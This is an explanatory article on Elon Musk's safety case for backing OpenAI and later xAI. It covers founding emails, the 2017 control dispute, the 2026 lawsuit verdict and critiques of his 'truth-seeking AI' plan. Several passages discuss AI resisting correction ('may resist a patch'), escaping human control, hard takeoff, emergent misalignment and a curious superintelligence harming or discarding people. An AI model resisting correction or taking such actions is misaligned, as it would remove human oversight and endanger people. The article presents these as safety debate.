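# Elon Musk's safety arguments for backing frontier AI labs, from OpenAI to xAI

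## Funding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned for more than a decade that artificial intelligence could destroy or dominate humanity. He has also helped found two companies to build it, giving safety as a reason both times. He co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, in 2015 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

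Frontier labs such as OpenAI and xAI are companies or institutes that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, including once it is more capable than they are.

Musk has voiced two fears about AGI. One is that it might escape human control because nobody aligned it properly. The other is that alignment might succeed and leave the AGI's owner with more power than anyone should have. The case for OpenAI relied much more on the second fear.

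### Musk, DeepMind and Larry Page

Musk's best-known early warning is that AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a line the blogger Scott Alexander soon used against him in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk is the main source for how this worry led to a lab. His *Complaint* (2024), which opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI, traces the worry to 2012, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited SpaceX's factory and talked about the dangers of AI. (Musk lost the later, federal version of the suit in May 2026 because he had filed too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).) In another account of a visit by Hassabis, quoted in Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Musk described Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on people, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow them there.

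In 2013, by Musk's account, he told Larry Page, then the head of Google, that AI systems might replace humans or make them extinct. Page replied that this would merely be the next stage of evolution and called him a "specist", someone who favours his own species over intelligent machines. Musk says he answered that yes, he was pro-human. At the end of that year, Musk learned that Google meant to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it first, and in an hour-long call Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed, and news of Google's purchase came out in January 2014. Musk began hosting dinners on how to counter Google, and in 2015 he met President Obama to argue for regulation, but no regulation followed.

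The purchase is public record, but this account of the quarrel comes from Musk. His lawyers wrote it down eleven years later for a lawsuit in which it helped him to show that he had feared Google early. His emails from 2016 confirm that he feared DeepMind at the time.

### The argument for a second lab

The idea for OpenAI came from Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who proposed it to Musk by email on 25 May 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and company releases, includes the message. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". In June Altman sent a governance plan, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". In his lawsuit, Musk also says that Altman approached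 him. Musk was receptive, having already tried to keep Google from acquiring DeepMind.

Nobody involved wrote the reasoning out as a formal argument. Put together from their emails, the counterweight argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI cannot be stopped. Altman began his May email by wondering whether anyone could keep humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Given that, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first.
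2. The leader would concentrate power. On 22 February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".
3. A rival with a better structure lowers the risk. Under Altman's June plan a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the researchers' financial upside would not depend on what they built. Musk's draft of the founding text, from 8 December 2015, promised to spread AI as broadly as possible, as an extension of individual human wills, so that its power "is not overly concentrated".
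4. So fund one. In April 2016 a New York Times reporter asked for Musk's reaction to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk wrote back that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI.

Altman asked whether anyone could stop AI, but not whether anyone could slow it down. The argument needs an answer to both questions, because if the arrival date of AGI can move, a lab founded to make AGI safer may also bring it closer. Restraint does appear in the emails, but as a lower priority than starting the lab. Altman was preparing a letter on regulation and proposed to hold it back until the lab was running.

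Musk based his premise about DeepMind on his reading of two men, Page and Hassabis. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, disputed that premise when the emails came out. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes him as writing that most of what they contained about DeepMind was "absolute rubbish" and that the staff were simply scientists trying to do good things with intelligence. Neither he nor Musk was a neutral witness. Musk also misjudged the timing. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, but no lab had AGI by 2019.

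The founders had not settled on what the better structure was. The June plan gave five people the final say on hard cases: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a fairly small group for a project against concentrated power. By November Altman was proposing a nonprofit whose board would have to consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published that exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to show that he had doubted the nonprofit from the beginning. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he told jurors at trial that OpenAI began as a nonprofit because he was concerned about AI safety and about companies like Google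 having sole control. His objection in the email was one line long and mostly about muddled pay incentives, and he went along with the nonprofit within weeks. Still, the email is hard to reconcile with the idea that the nonprofit form was the whole point for him.

### What Musk promised and what he gave

*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) recounts that Altman and the co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015, Musk told them this would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google or Facebook, and that they should announce $1 billion. He wrote, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

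OpenAI announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. Between 2016 and 2020, it received about $133.2 million from all donors, according to tax filings it cited in a court motion (OpenAI, 2025). Read literally, Musk's email committed him to covering the gap of more than $850 million, although he had set no schedule.

Musk's own contribution is usually given as either $44 million or $38 million. He alleged in his 2024 suit that he had contributed more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020, Michigan Public (2024) reported. OpenAI's reply, "less than $45M", is consistent with both figures. The lower figure came later, after both sides had exchanged documents. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (on FindLaw), put the total at approximately $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7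 million in office rent up to September 2020. Without the rent, about $25 million remains, or five quarterly payments. This agrees with the testimony of Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, who described quarterly payments for about one year in Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*.

The most likely explanation is that the $44 million was alleged before legal discovery, and the exhibits then supported $38 million. It is unclear where the other $6 million went, or whether it existed. Different start and end dates don't explain the gap, because both figures run to 2020. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026), however, dates the $38 million to December 2015 through May 2017, which fits the quarterly payments but leaves out most of the rent. Musk accepted the lower figure under oath, saying "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million",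 though he had posted in 2023 that he gave $100 million.

Musk gave under 4% of the announced billion and a bit under 30% of what OpenAI received in those years. According to Bloomberg's report of the trial, he replied that he also gave his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. This has some support, since in the week of the launch he called recruiting his "absolute top priority" and offered to telephone anyone who was wavering. He also said he had been losing trust in the team from around 2017, the year the founders fought over control.

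### Why openness was supposed to be safer

Musk and Altman explained the "open" in OpenAI to the journalist Steven Levy in December 2015, in an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes at length. Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a small number of AIs, and thought "probably many is good". Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil if he could use its work. Altman replied that humanity contains its bad members because most people are good and act together, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He saw the danger as a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. Brockman made the same argument to a magazine in March 2016, with Musk's approval, saying that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check.

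Alexander thought they were guarding against the wrong disaster. He argued that if Dr. Evil could control a superintelligence at all, humanity would already have been luckier than it had any right to expect. He asked readers to picture a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only cares about finishing first and has the advantage because he skips the tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

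How bad this is depends on two further claims. The first is that AI could have a "hard takeoff", going from roughly animal-level to far beyond human in a very short time. Alexander took this seriously because evolution needed some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. A jump like that would leave no long period in which many equal AIs balance one another. The second is that AI may be hard to control. A program does what its code specifies, which may not be what its programmers meant, and a program smarter than they are may resist a patch. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. Otherwise, he argued, openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. He could not think of a monopoly bad enough to justify that risk, since governments break up monopolies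 and even Larry Page ruling the world would leave humans alive. He concluded that AI should not be open source, any more than nuclear weapons should.

Hassabis sent Musk the essay. The early release of the emails hid his name, but it appears in the trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). On 2 January 2016 Hassabis congratulated Musk on a rocket landing, told him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarized the essay fairly and then conceded its point. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI. "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was the right strategy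 for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Only weeks before, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

OpenAI treats Musk's "Yup" to Sutskever as proof that he knew the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. Musk pleads that the founders agreed on open source subject only to countervailing safety considerations. A one-word reply, sent within minutes on a Saturday morning, is weak evidence of his detailed views on openness. But that March, Brockman also cleared answers with Musk stating that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and Musk replied, "Sounds good". He clearly accepted some closing of the science. These exchanges don't establish whether he accepted closing it for commercial reasons, which Sutskever had not raised.

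The concession also weakened the counterweight argument. If the lab stops sharing its work just as the technology becomes powerful, openness no longer spreads that power, and the argument depends entirely on who controls the lab.

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, about models that anyone can download and run. By then AI had become very good at hacking, which made the Dr. Evil scenario more plausible. Defenders of open models reply that criminals will get them anyway and that good people can use them for defence, which is close to what Altman told Levy.

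### The race objection

Keeping the science secret would address the complaint about openness, but not the complaint that OpenAI existed at all. Alignment takes time, and while a lab with a comfortable lead can stop to test, one with a rival close behind has to choose between testing and staying ahead. Each new lab therefore speeds up the competition and leaves everyone less time for safety, however sincere its founders are, because rivals respond to its progress.

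Hoffman stated his conclusion in the title of his essay. Alexander had nearly reached the same conclusion in 2015, when he wrote that intense competition was forcing labs to sacrifice every other value to speed. His later blog, Astral Codex Ten, stated more bluntly that an AI race was the one thing everyone had been trying to avoid in the early 2010s.

The standard reply is that the race would have happened anyway. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that several groups are near the cutting edge and the others won't slow down if one does, so at least one of them should care about alignment. Scott Alexander's reporting gives this some support. People in the field had told him in 2015 that the competition was already heating up, and he partly excused OpenAI as an act of desperation, a risky way for a safety-minded developer to get ahead.

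The two sides disagree mainly about whether a rival to Google lowers the risk, and less about whether AGI can be stopped. Hoffman and Alexander can accept that AGI is coming and still deny that another entrant helps, because ten more years of alignment work before it arrives would be very valuable. Musk has to believe either that the arrival date was more or less fixed or that Google would have wasted the extra time. He cites his quarrel with Page as evidence for the second. De Freitas objects on different grounds, denying that DeepMind was trying to concentrate power.

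The emails contain some evidence on whether OpenAI intensified the race between labs. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to raise offers further, and wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reported that Musk, questioned under oath in September 2025, said hiring people away from DeepMind had caused a falling-out. This is how a new lab would be expected to behave if the race objection is right. But the salary figures Brockman listed for Musk in February 2016, in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, also show Facebook paying one researcher $800,000 a year and verbally offering another about $1.25 million. OpenAI joined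 a bidding war that had already begun and pushed salaries up. Nobody has measured how many months sooner, if at all, AGI will arrive as a result.

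## The 2018 break and the lawsuit over OpenAI's mission

By 2017, OpenAI's founders were more worried about computing power than salaries. In June, Sutskever told Musk that a lab needed a cluster ten to a hundred times larger than before to compete. In July he asked to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware. A charity was unlikely to raise that much. The founders fell out over what kind of organization to build instead, and their emails about it became exhibits when Musk sued seven years later.

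### The terms of September 2017

Musk was open to a for-profit OpenAI. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to the lab, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as "maybe another reason to change course". When OpenAI's program beat top players at the video game Dota 2 in August, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. These messages and most of the others from the quarrel are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

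Control of the new company was harder to settle. According to Zilis's notes of 28 August, Sutskever and Brockman would accept near-full control by Musk for two or three years if he gave the work five to ten hours a week, but they insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk told Zilis that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start a company.

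The talks went on anyway. On 4 September Zilis asked Brockman about a proposal that would always give Musk three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger. Brockman added that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60", meaning per cent. (OpenAI later credited this line to Zilis, but the archive has it as Brockman's, which fits the conversation better.)

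Musk set out his terms in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three more seats. Other investors and independent members would then join until the board had twelve people, or more likely sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Musk would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would "change quickly". His four seats would give him 57% of the votes on the initial board of seven, a third on a board of twelve, and 25% on a board of sixteen, which he called his minimum comfort level. On a board of sixteen, he and his three co-founders would together have only seven votes. If everyone else they had invited was truly against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

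Although the plan provided for Musk to give up control, his four appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's shares might also have let him keep control. Zilis had asked what a shareholding was worth if the board had all the power, and Brockman replied that the real question was when, if ever, the company would move to a traditional board. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so someone with 50–60% of the voting shares could choose them. Musk wrote that he was "super tired" and didn't want to overcomplicate things. He may well have meant to let the board grow, but he didn't set a date or guarantee it in his email.

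Two days later, on Musk's instructions, his money manager Birchall registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies as a public benefit corporation, or B-corp, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that in the negotiations Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned before by not having it, wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and talked about his children controlling AGI. The emails are better evidence than this account, which OpenAI published three months before the trial without any notes from 2017 to support the remark about the children.

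Sutskever and Brockman replied to the terms on 20 September. They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but that his structure left "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They noted that he had told them he did not want such control, yet he insisted on being CEO while saying he hated the role. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, so they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the question of control.

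Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He told them they could either leave or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Within the hour he added that his earlier terms were no longer available, but he did not respond to the point about dictatorship.

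### Tesla as the counterweight

According to OpenAI, Musk then wanted the others to prove their commitment to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and signing a non-solicitation agreement. They never agreed. The best evidence for Musk's side is Brockman's private journal entry for 6 November, which Musk's lawyers obtained. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were doing a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He expected that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He thought converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

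OpenAI replies that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions, and rejected them because he did not want to deceive him. This is a fair answer to the charge of lying but a weaker one to the last line, because OpenAI did create a for-profit arm without Musk sixteen months later. By then, however, Musk had left and Altman had shown him the plan.

In January 2018 Musk twice changed his mind about what OpenAI should do. In mid-January, by OpenAI's account, he backed an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens meant to raise $10 billion. The plan would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla, sent him figures showing that Google dominated the submissions to a leading AI conference. Within the hour Musk wrote to the founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".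 He now rejected the coin offering, saying everyone involved would lose their credibility. The only options he could think of were to greatly expand OpenAI, with much larger donations and a stronger board, to greatly expand Tesla's AI work, or perhaps to do both.

That night Karpathy argued for attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI was burning cash, he wrote, and could not reach Google's scale on its current funding. If it kept publishing research but couldn't compete, it might be "making things worse", since Google could copy every advance for free. Becoming a for-profit would attract investors, but OpenAI would have to build a product from scratch, and the investors might push it in the wrong direction. With Tesla, OpenAI would speed up work on self-driving, which would sell more cars and trucks, and the revenue would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and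 Brockman before four in the morning and called it "exactly right". He wrote that even with Tesla, the probability of being a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

OpenAI says the offer came with an immediate billion-dollar budget, and that its team did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already raised the main objection in September, when the founders were considering buying a chip company through Tesla. They said that Tesla has a duty to maximize shareholder returns, which was not OpenAI's mission. On 31 January, Brockman responded by proposing to expand OpenAI and try to keep it a nonprofit. He also wanted more work on safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk's emails from that week are about catching up with Google and don't mention safety.

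Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. According to OpenAI, he told staff at a farewell meeting on the 20th to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. In December he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He was right about the need for money, and OpenAI went on to take $13 billion from Microsoft through the kind of structure he later sued over. By May 2026 it was valued at around $852 billion.

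### "Sounds fine"

Musk was shown the main steps towards that structure in advance. In April 2018 Altman sent him the draft OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI also said that it would need substantial resources and expected to publish less. Musk replied, "Sounds fine".

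In March 2019 Altman sent Musk the announcement of a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, anything above that would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board would stay in charge. Altman mentioned he was also discussing an investment of several billion dollars. Musk's only recorded response, five days later, was to ask Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm".

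Musk's tone changed once Microsoft was involved. The Mendocino Voice (2026) traces this to September 2020, when OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3 and Musk posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In October 2022 he texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion, and wrote, "This is a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it felt bad and reminded him that OpenAI had offered him equity, which he had not wanted.

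### Profit, or profit without his control

Musk's public complaint is that his co-founders turned a charity into a business. OpenAI's answer is that he wanted the business for himself.

The emails show that Musk did not object to profit as such. By early 2018 he had agreed that a for-profit might be needed, asked to own more than half of it, had a company registered and proposed moving the lab to Tesla. The best evidence that he acted on principle is in notes of a September 2017 call, where he said that the new company must be "essentially philanthropic", must not lose the moral high ground, and should leave the nonprofit in existence "in some form". His lawyers quoted the remark about philanthropy in a court filing. OpenAI pointed out that they had left out the rest of the sentence, where he said that the company would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something".

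OpenAI's interpretation fits the evidence better. Except for the coin offering, which Musk supported for about two weeks, the for-profit plans he backed would have left him in charge. But he does not seem to have wanted the money, since he turned down equity several times and kept paying the lab's rent after he left. He also let the capped-profit company go ahead in 2019 without protest, although he had no control over it. If he opposed any for-profit OpenAI that he did not run, he had reason to object then.

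The most likely explanation is that in 2019 Musk thought OpenAI was finished. He had given it no chance three months earlier, and he had little reason to fight for control of a company he expected to become irrelevant. By October 2022 it was worth $20 billion. This is an inference from the timing, but it explains both his silence and his later anger.

Musk had helped found OpenAI on the argument that no one person should be trusted with AGI. His co-founders noticed that his demand for control made an exception for himself, at least at first. He could have defended the demand as a safety measure by arguing that he would use AGI better than Larry Page would.

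### The suits and the 2025 bid

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then withdrew the case and filed again in federal court that August, adding racketeering claims. Microsoft became a defendant in November. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that his attempt before trial to stop OpenAI's conversion failed. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, he dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began.

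Musk's two remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first alleged that they had violated the legal duty to use donated assets for the charitable purpose for which they were given, and the second that they had made money they had no right to keep. Musk wanted at least $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and an end to the for-profit structure. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the damages were to go to a charitable trust rather than to Musk.

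To win, Musk had to show that his gifts came with conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) gives the fullest account of his attempt. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years in 2015, Musk replied that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman promised a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk's lawyers said OpenAI then moved its staff and intellectual property into a company in which Brockman came to hold a $30 billion stake.

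The defendants replied that the donations were not specific enough to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent them years earlier. They said Musk was suing because he had failed to get control and now had a competitor to protect. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion. The stake makes the charity rich, but Musk also objected to who runs the company and for what purpose.

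In February 2025, while the case was pending, a group led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* (Nolan, 2025) described the bid as an obstacle to Altman's restructuring. Two days after that article, *Elon Musk says he'll withdraw his $97 billion bid* (Botros, 2025) reported that Musk would drop the bid if OpenAI halted its move to a for-profit. That offer is consistent with wanting to stop the conversion. But the other bidders were for-profit investors, and at trial OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that the group would have run the assets as a business. If the bid had succeeded, Musk would have had the control he asked for in 2017.

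### On the witness stand

Musk testified first, from 28 to 30 April 2026 in Oakland. In testimony that Roytburg (2026) called colourful, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and compared the bad outcome to *Terminator* and the good one to *Star Trek*.

Musk no longer claimed to have opposed every for-profit. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) summarized his testimony as saying that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected when it overshadowed the nonprofit. In *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, Ortutay (2026) described Savitt pressing him on whether capped profits were acceptable. "It depends on how high the cap is," Musk said, adding that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was really a for-profit. This position is coherent, but the draft he received in 2019 stated a cap of 100 times the investment, and he did not object to it then.

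Savitt also asked why Musk had not started another nonprofit in the eight years since he left. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it," Musk answered. The Mendocino Voice called this exchange his best moment under cross-examination and reported that he added, "Why would I create another one?" The answer is a poor safety argument, because if a lab has to be a nonprofit to be trusted with AGI, losing the first one is a reason to found a second, but Musk founded xAI instead.

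Musk confirmed that xAI is a for-profit business and that it has not open-sourced its latest models. Asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning trained its own AI to imitate them, he said "partly" and called it standard practice. He did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. Later in the trial, an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety.

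Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept most of the safety debate out of the trial. She barred Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's expert witness, from discussing catastrophe or human extinction, and did not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about AI safety. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, though she thought a federal court might hold one some day. The trial therefore produced little evidence on whether OpenAI became more dangerous as it became more commercial, the part of Musk's complaint that matters most for safety.

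Musk's lawyer Steven Molo objected that extinction was a real risk. The judge answered, "I believe that you believe that," and said it was ironic that Musk was developing the same technology. With the jury out of the room, she also said that the "entire trial is a gigantic irony", since Musk was building a for-profit company "in the exact space". She added that people would not want to trust Musk with humanity's future. These remarks were not legal findings.

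### A verdict about the deadline

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that both claims were too late under the statute of limitations, the deadline for suing once a claimant knew, or should have known, of the harm. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the case from the bench, including the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

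On timing, Musk argued that it was only in late 2022 that he understood what had happened, because of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI. His own posts made this hard to believe. The claim against Microsoft depended on what he knew before November 2021, and Microsoft's lawyer read him his September 2020 post about OpenAI being captured. Musk said he had meant it, but that Altman had reassured him afterwards.

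Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire away its staff for a rival AI business.

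Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He is right that the court did not reach the merits, but he also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which no court has found.

The same day, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when a claim expired is a question of fact. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), the law professor Shari Diamond said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so Musk has to get the judge's own decision overturned.

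## xAI and the claim that a truth-seeking AI is safer

Musk set up his second AI company in the same month that he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status* dates xAI's start as a Nevada company to March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter on 22 March. It asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 17 April Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", a truth-seeking AI, as a third option beside Google and OpenAI. He announced xAI on 12 July, and in November the company began releasing its chatbot, Grok, to users of X, his social media platform.

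A pause would not have set xAI back, because it had no model yet, and would have given it time to catch up. Musk's signature on the call for a pause is therefore weak evidence that he would give anything up for safety, although it is consistent with the case for regulation he made to Obama in 2015.

"If I could press pause on AI or advanced AI digital superintelligence, I would," Musk said in a July 2023 online discussion, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), but he added that this didn't seem realistic. He said he had been somewhat reluctant to work on AI because the power of a superintelligence worried him. At a Y Combinator event in June 2025, he said he had put off working on AI until he realized that it was coming with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

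This is the counterweight argument without one of its premises. Musk's wish to take part explains why he built an AI, but gives no one else a reason to welcome it, especially since the race objection applies to a third lab as much as to a second. OpenAI's structure had provided that reason in 2015, and in 2023 Musk replaced it with the claim that xAI would build a better kind of mind.

### The truth-seeking argument

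Musk thinks a superintelligence that wants above all to understand the universe would keep humanity around. It would find humanity "much more interesting than not", he argues, just as Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars, and if people disappeared it would lose one of the most interesting things it had to study. He called this argument the best thing he could come up with on AI safety.

Musk preferred truth-seeking to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that a moral goal might flip into its opposite, which he called the Waluigi problem, after the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. The theory is that developers who train an AI to be good have to give it a detailed idea of goodness, and the reverse of that idea describes a villain. A small disturbance might then be enough to make the AI behave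 like the villain. Musk thought OpenAI was running this risk by teaching its models that some things are good and others are not.

Although Scott Alexander had criticized OpenAI's openness in 2015, he felt "deep affection" for Musk's plan and agreed that there was something creepy about building one culture's morality into an AI. He wrote that even people who share the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 should worry about making those values permanent, because that could end moral progress. He also acknowledged that the plan might be a first draft.

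He was less convinced by the Waluigi argument, which holds that training an AI toward a goal can flip it to the opposite goal. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and the training never turned it into a Nazi. When he asked it to praise a series of harmless historical figures and then Hitler, it refused to praise Hitler. He added that if goals do flip, curiosity could flip too, producing an AI that prefers dull moon rocks to interesting cities.

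The evidence for something like Waluigi is stronger now. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on a narrow set of bad outputs can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *AI #132 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passed on a report that even training on scatological text does this to some extent, and he thought it plausible that such training partly reverses a model's alignment. This makes Musk's worry more reasonable than it looked in 2023, but it doesn't support his solution, because Alexander's point about curiosity flipping still stands.

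### What a curious AI would do with people

Alexander's main objection is that an AI could be curious about people without caring about them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or keep half of humanity happy and the other half miserable as a control group. It might also get bored with happy humans, just as scientists who built colonies of contented rats went back to less pleasant experiments once they had seen what happened.

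Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related point about resources in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. They write that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths, and the AI could learn more by spending the same land and energy on something else. Alexander had imagined one version of this, in which the AI scans everyone, discards the originals and runs simulations that use few resources.

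These objections are strong because Musk makes the wrong comparison. He compares a world with people to an empty one, and people are probably more interesting than nothing. But a superintelligence would compare people with everything else it could make from the same atoms. Even if it kept some people, it would not need eight billion of them, or need them to be free.

The question of whose morality an AI should follow also applies to this argument, because which truths people find interesting depends on what they care about. An AI that judged interest by a formula might rank random noise above people, since noise is harder to predict. To rule that out, a developer has to decide what should count as interesting, and to whom.

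In a November 2025 interview with the Indian podcaster Nikhil Kamath, Musk widened the goal from truth-seeking to truth, beauty and curiosity, which he named as the values that matter most in an AI. He also argued that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods could drive it insane. This is easier to defend than his original claim that truth-seeking is the main reason an AI would spare humanity, since people can hardly supervise an AI that deceives them or itself. But it supports honesty only as one safeguard among several.

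### Whether anyone could build one

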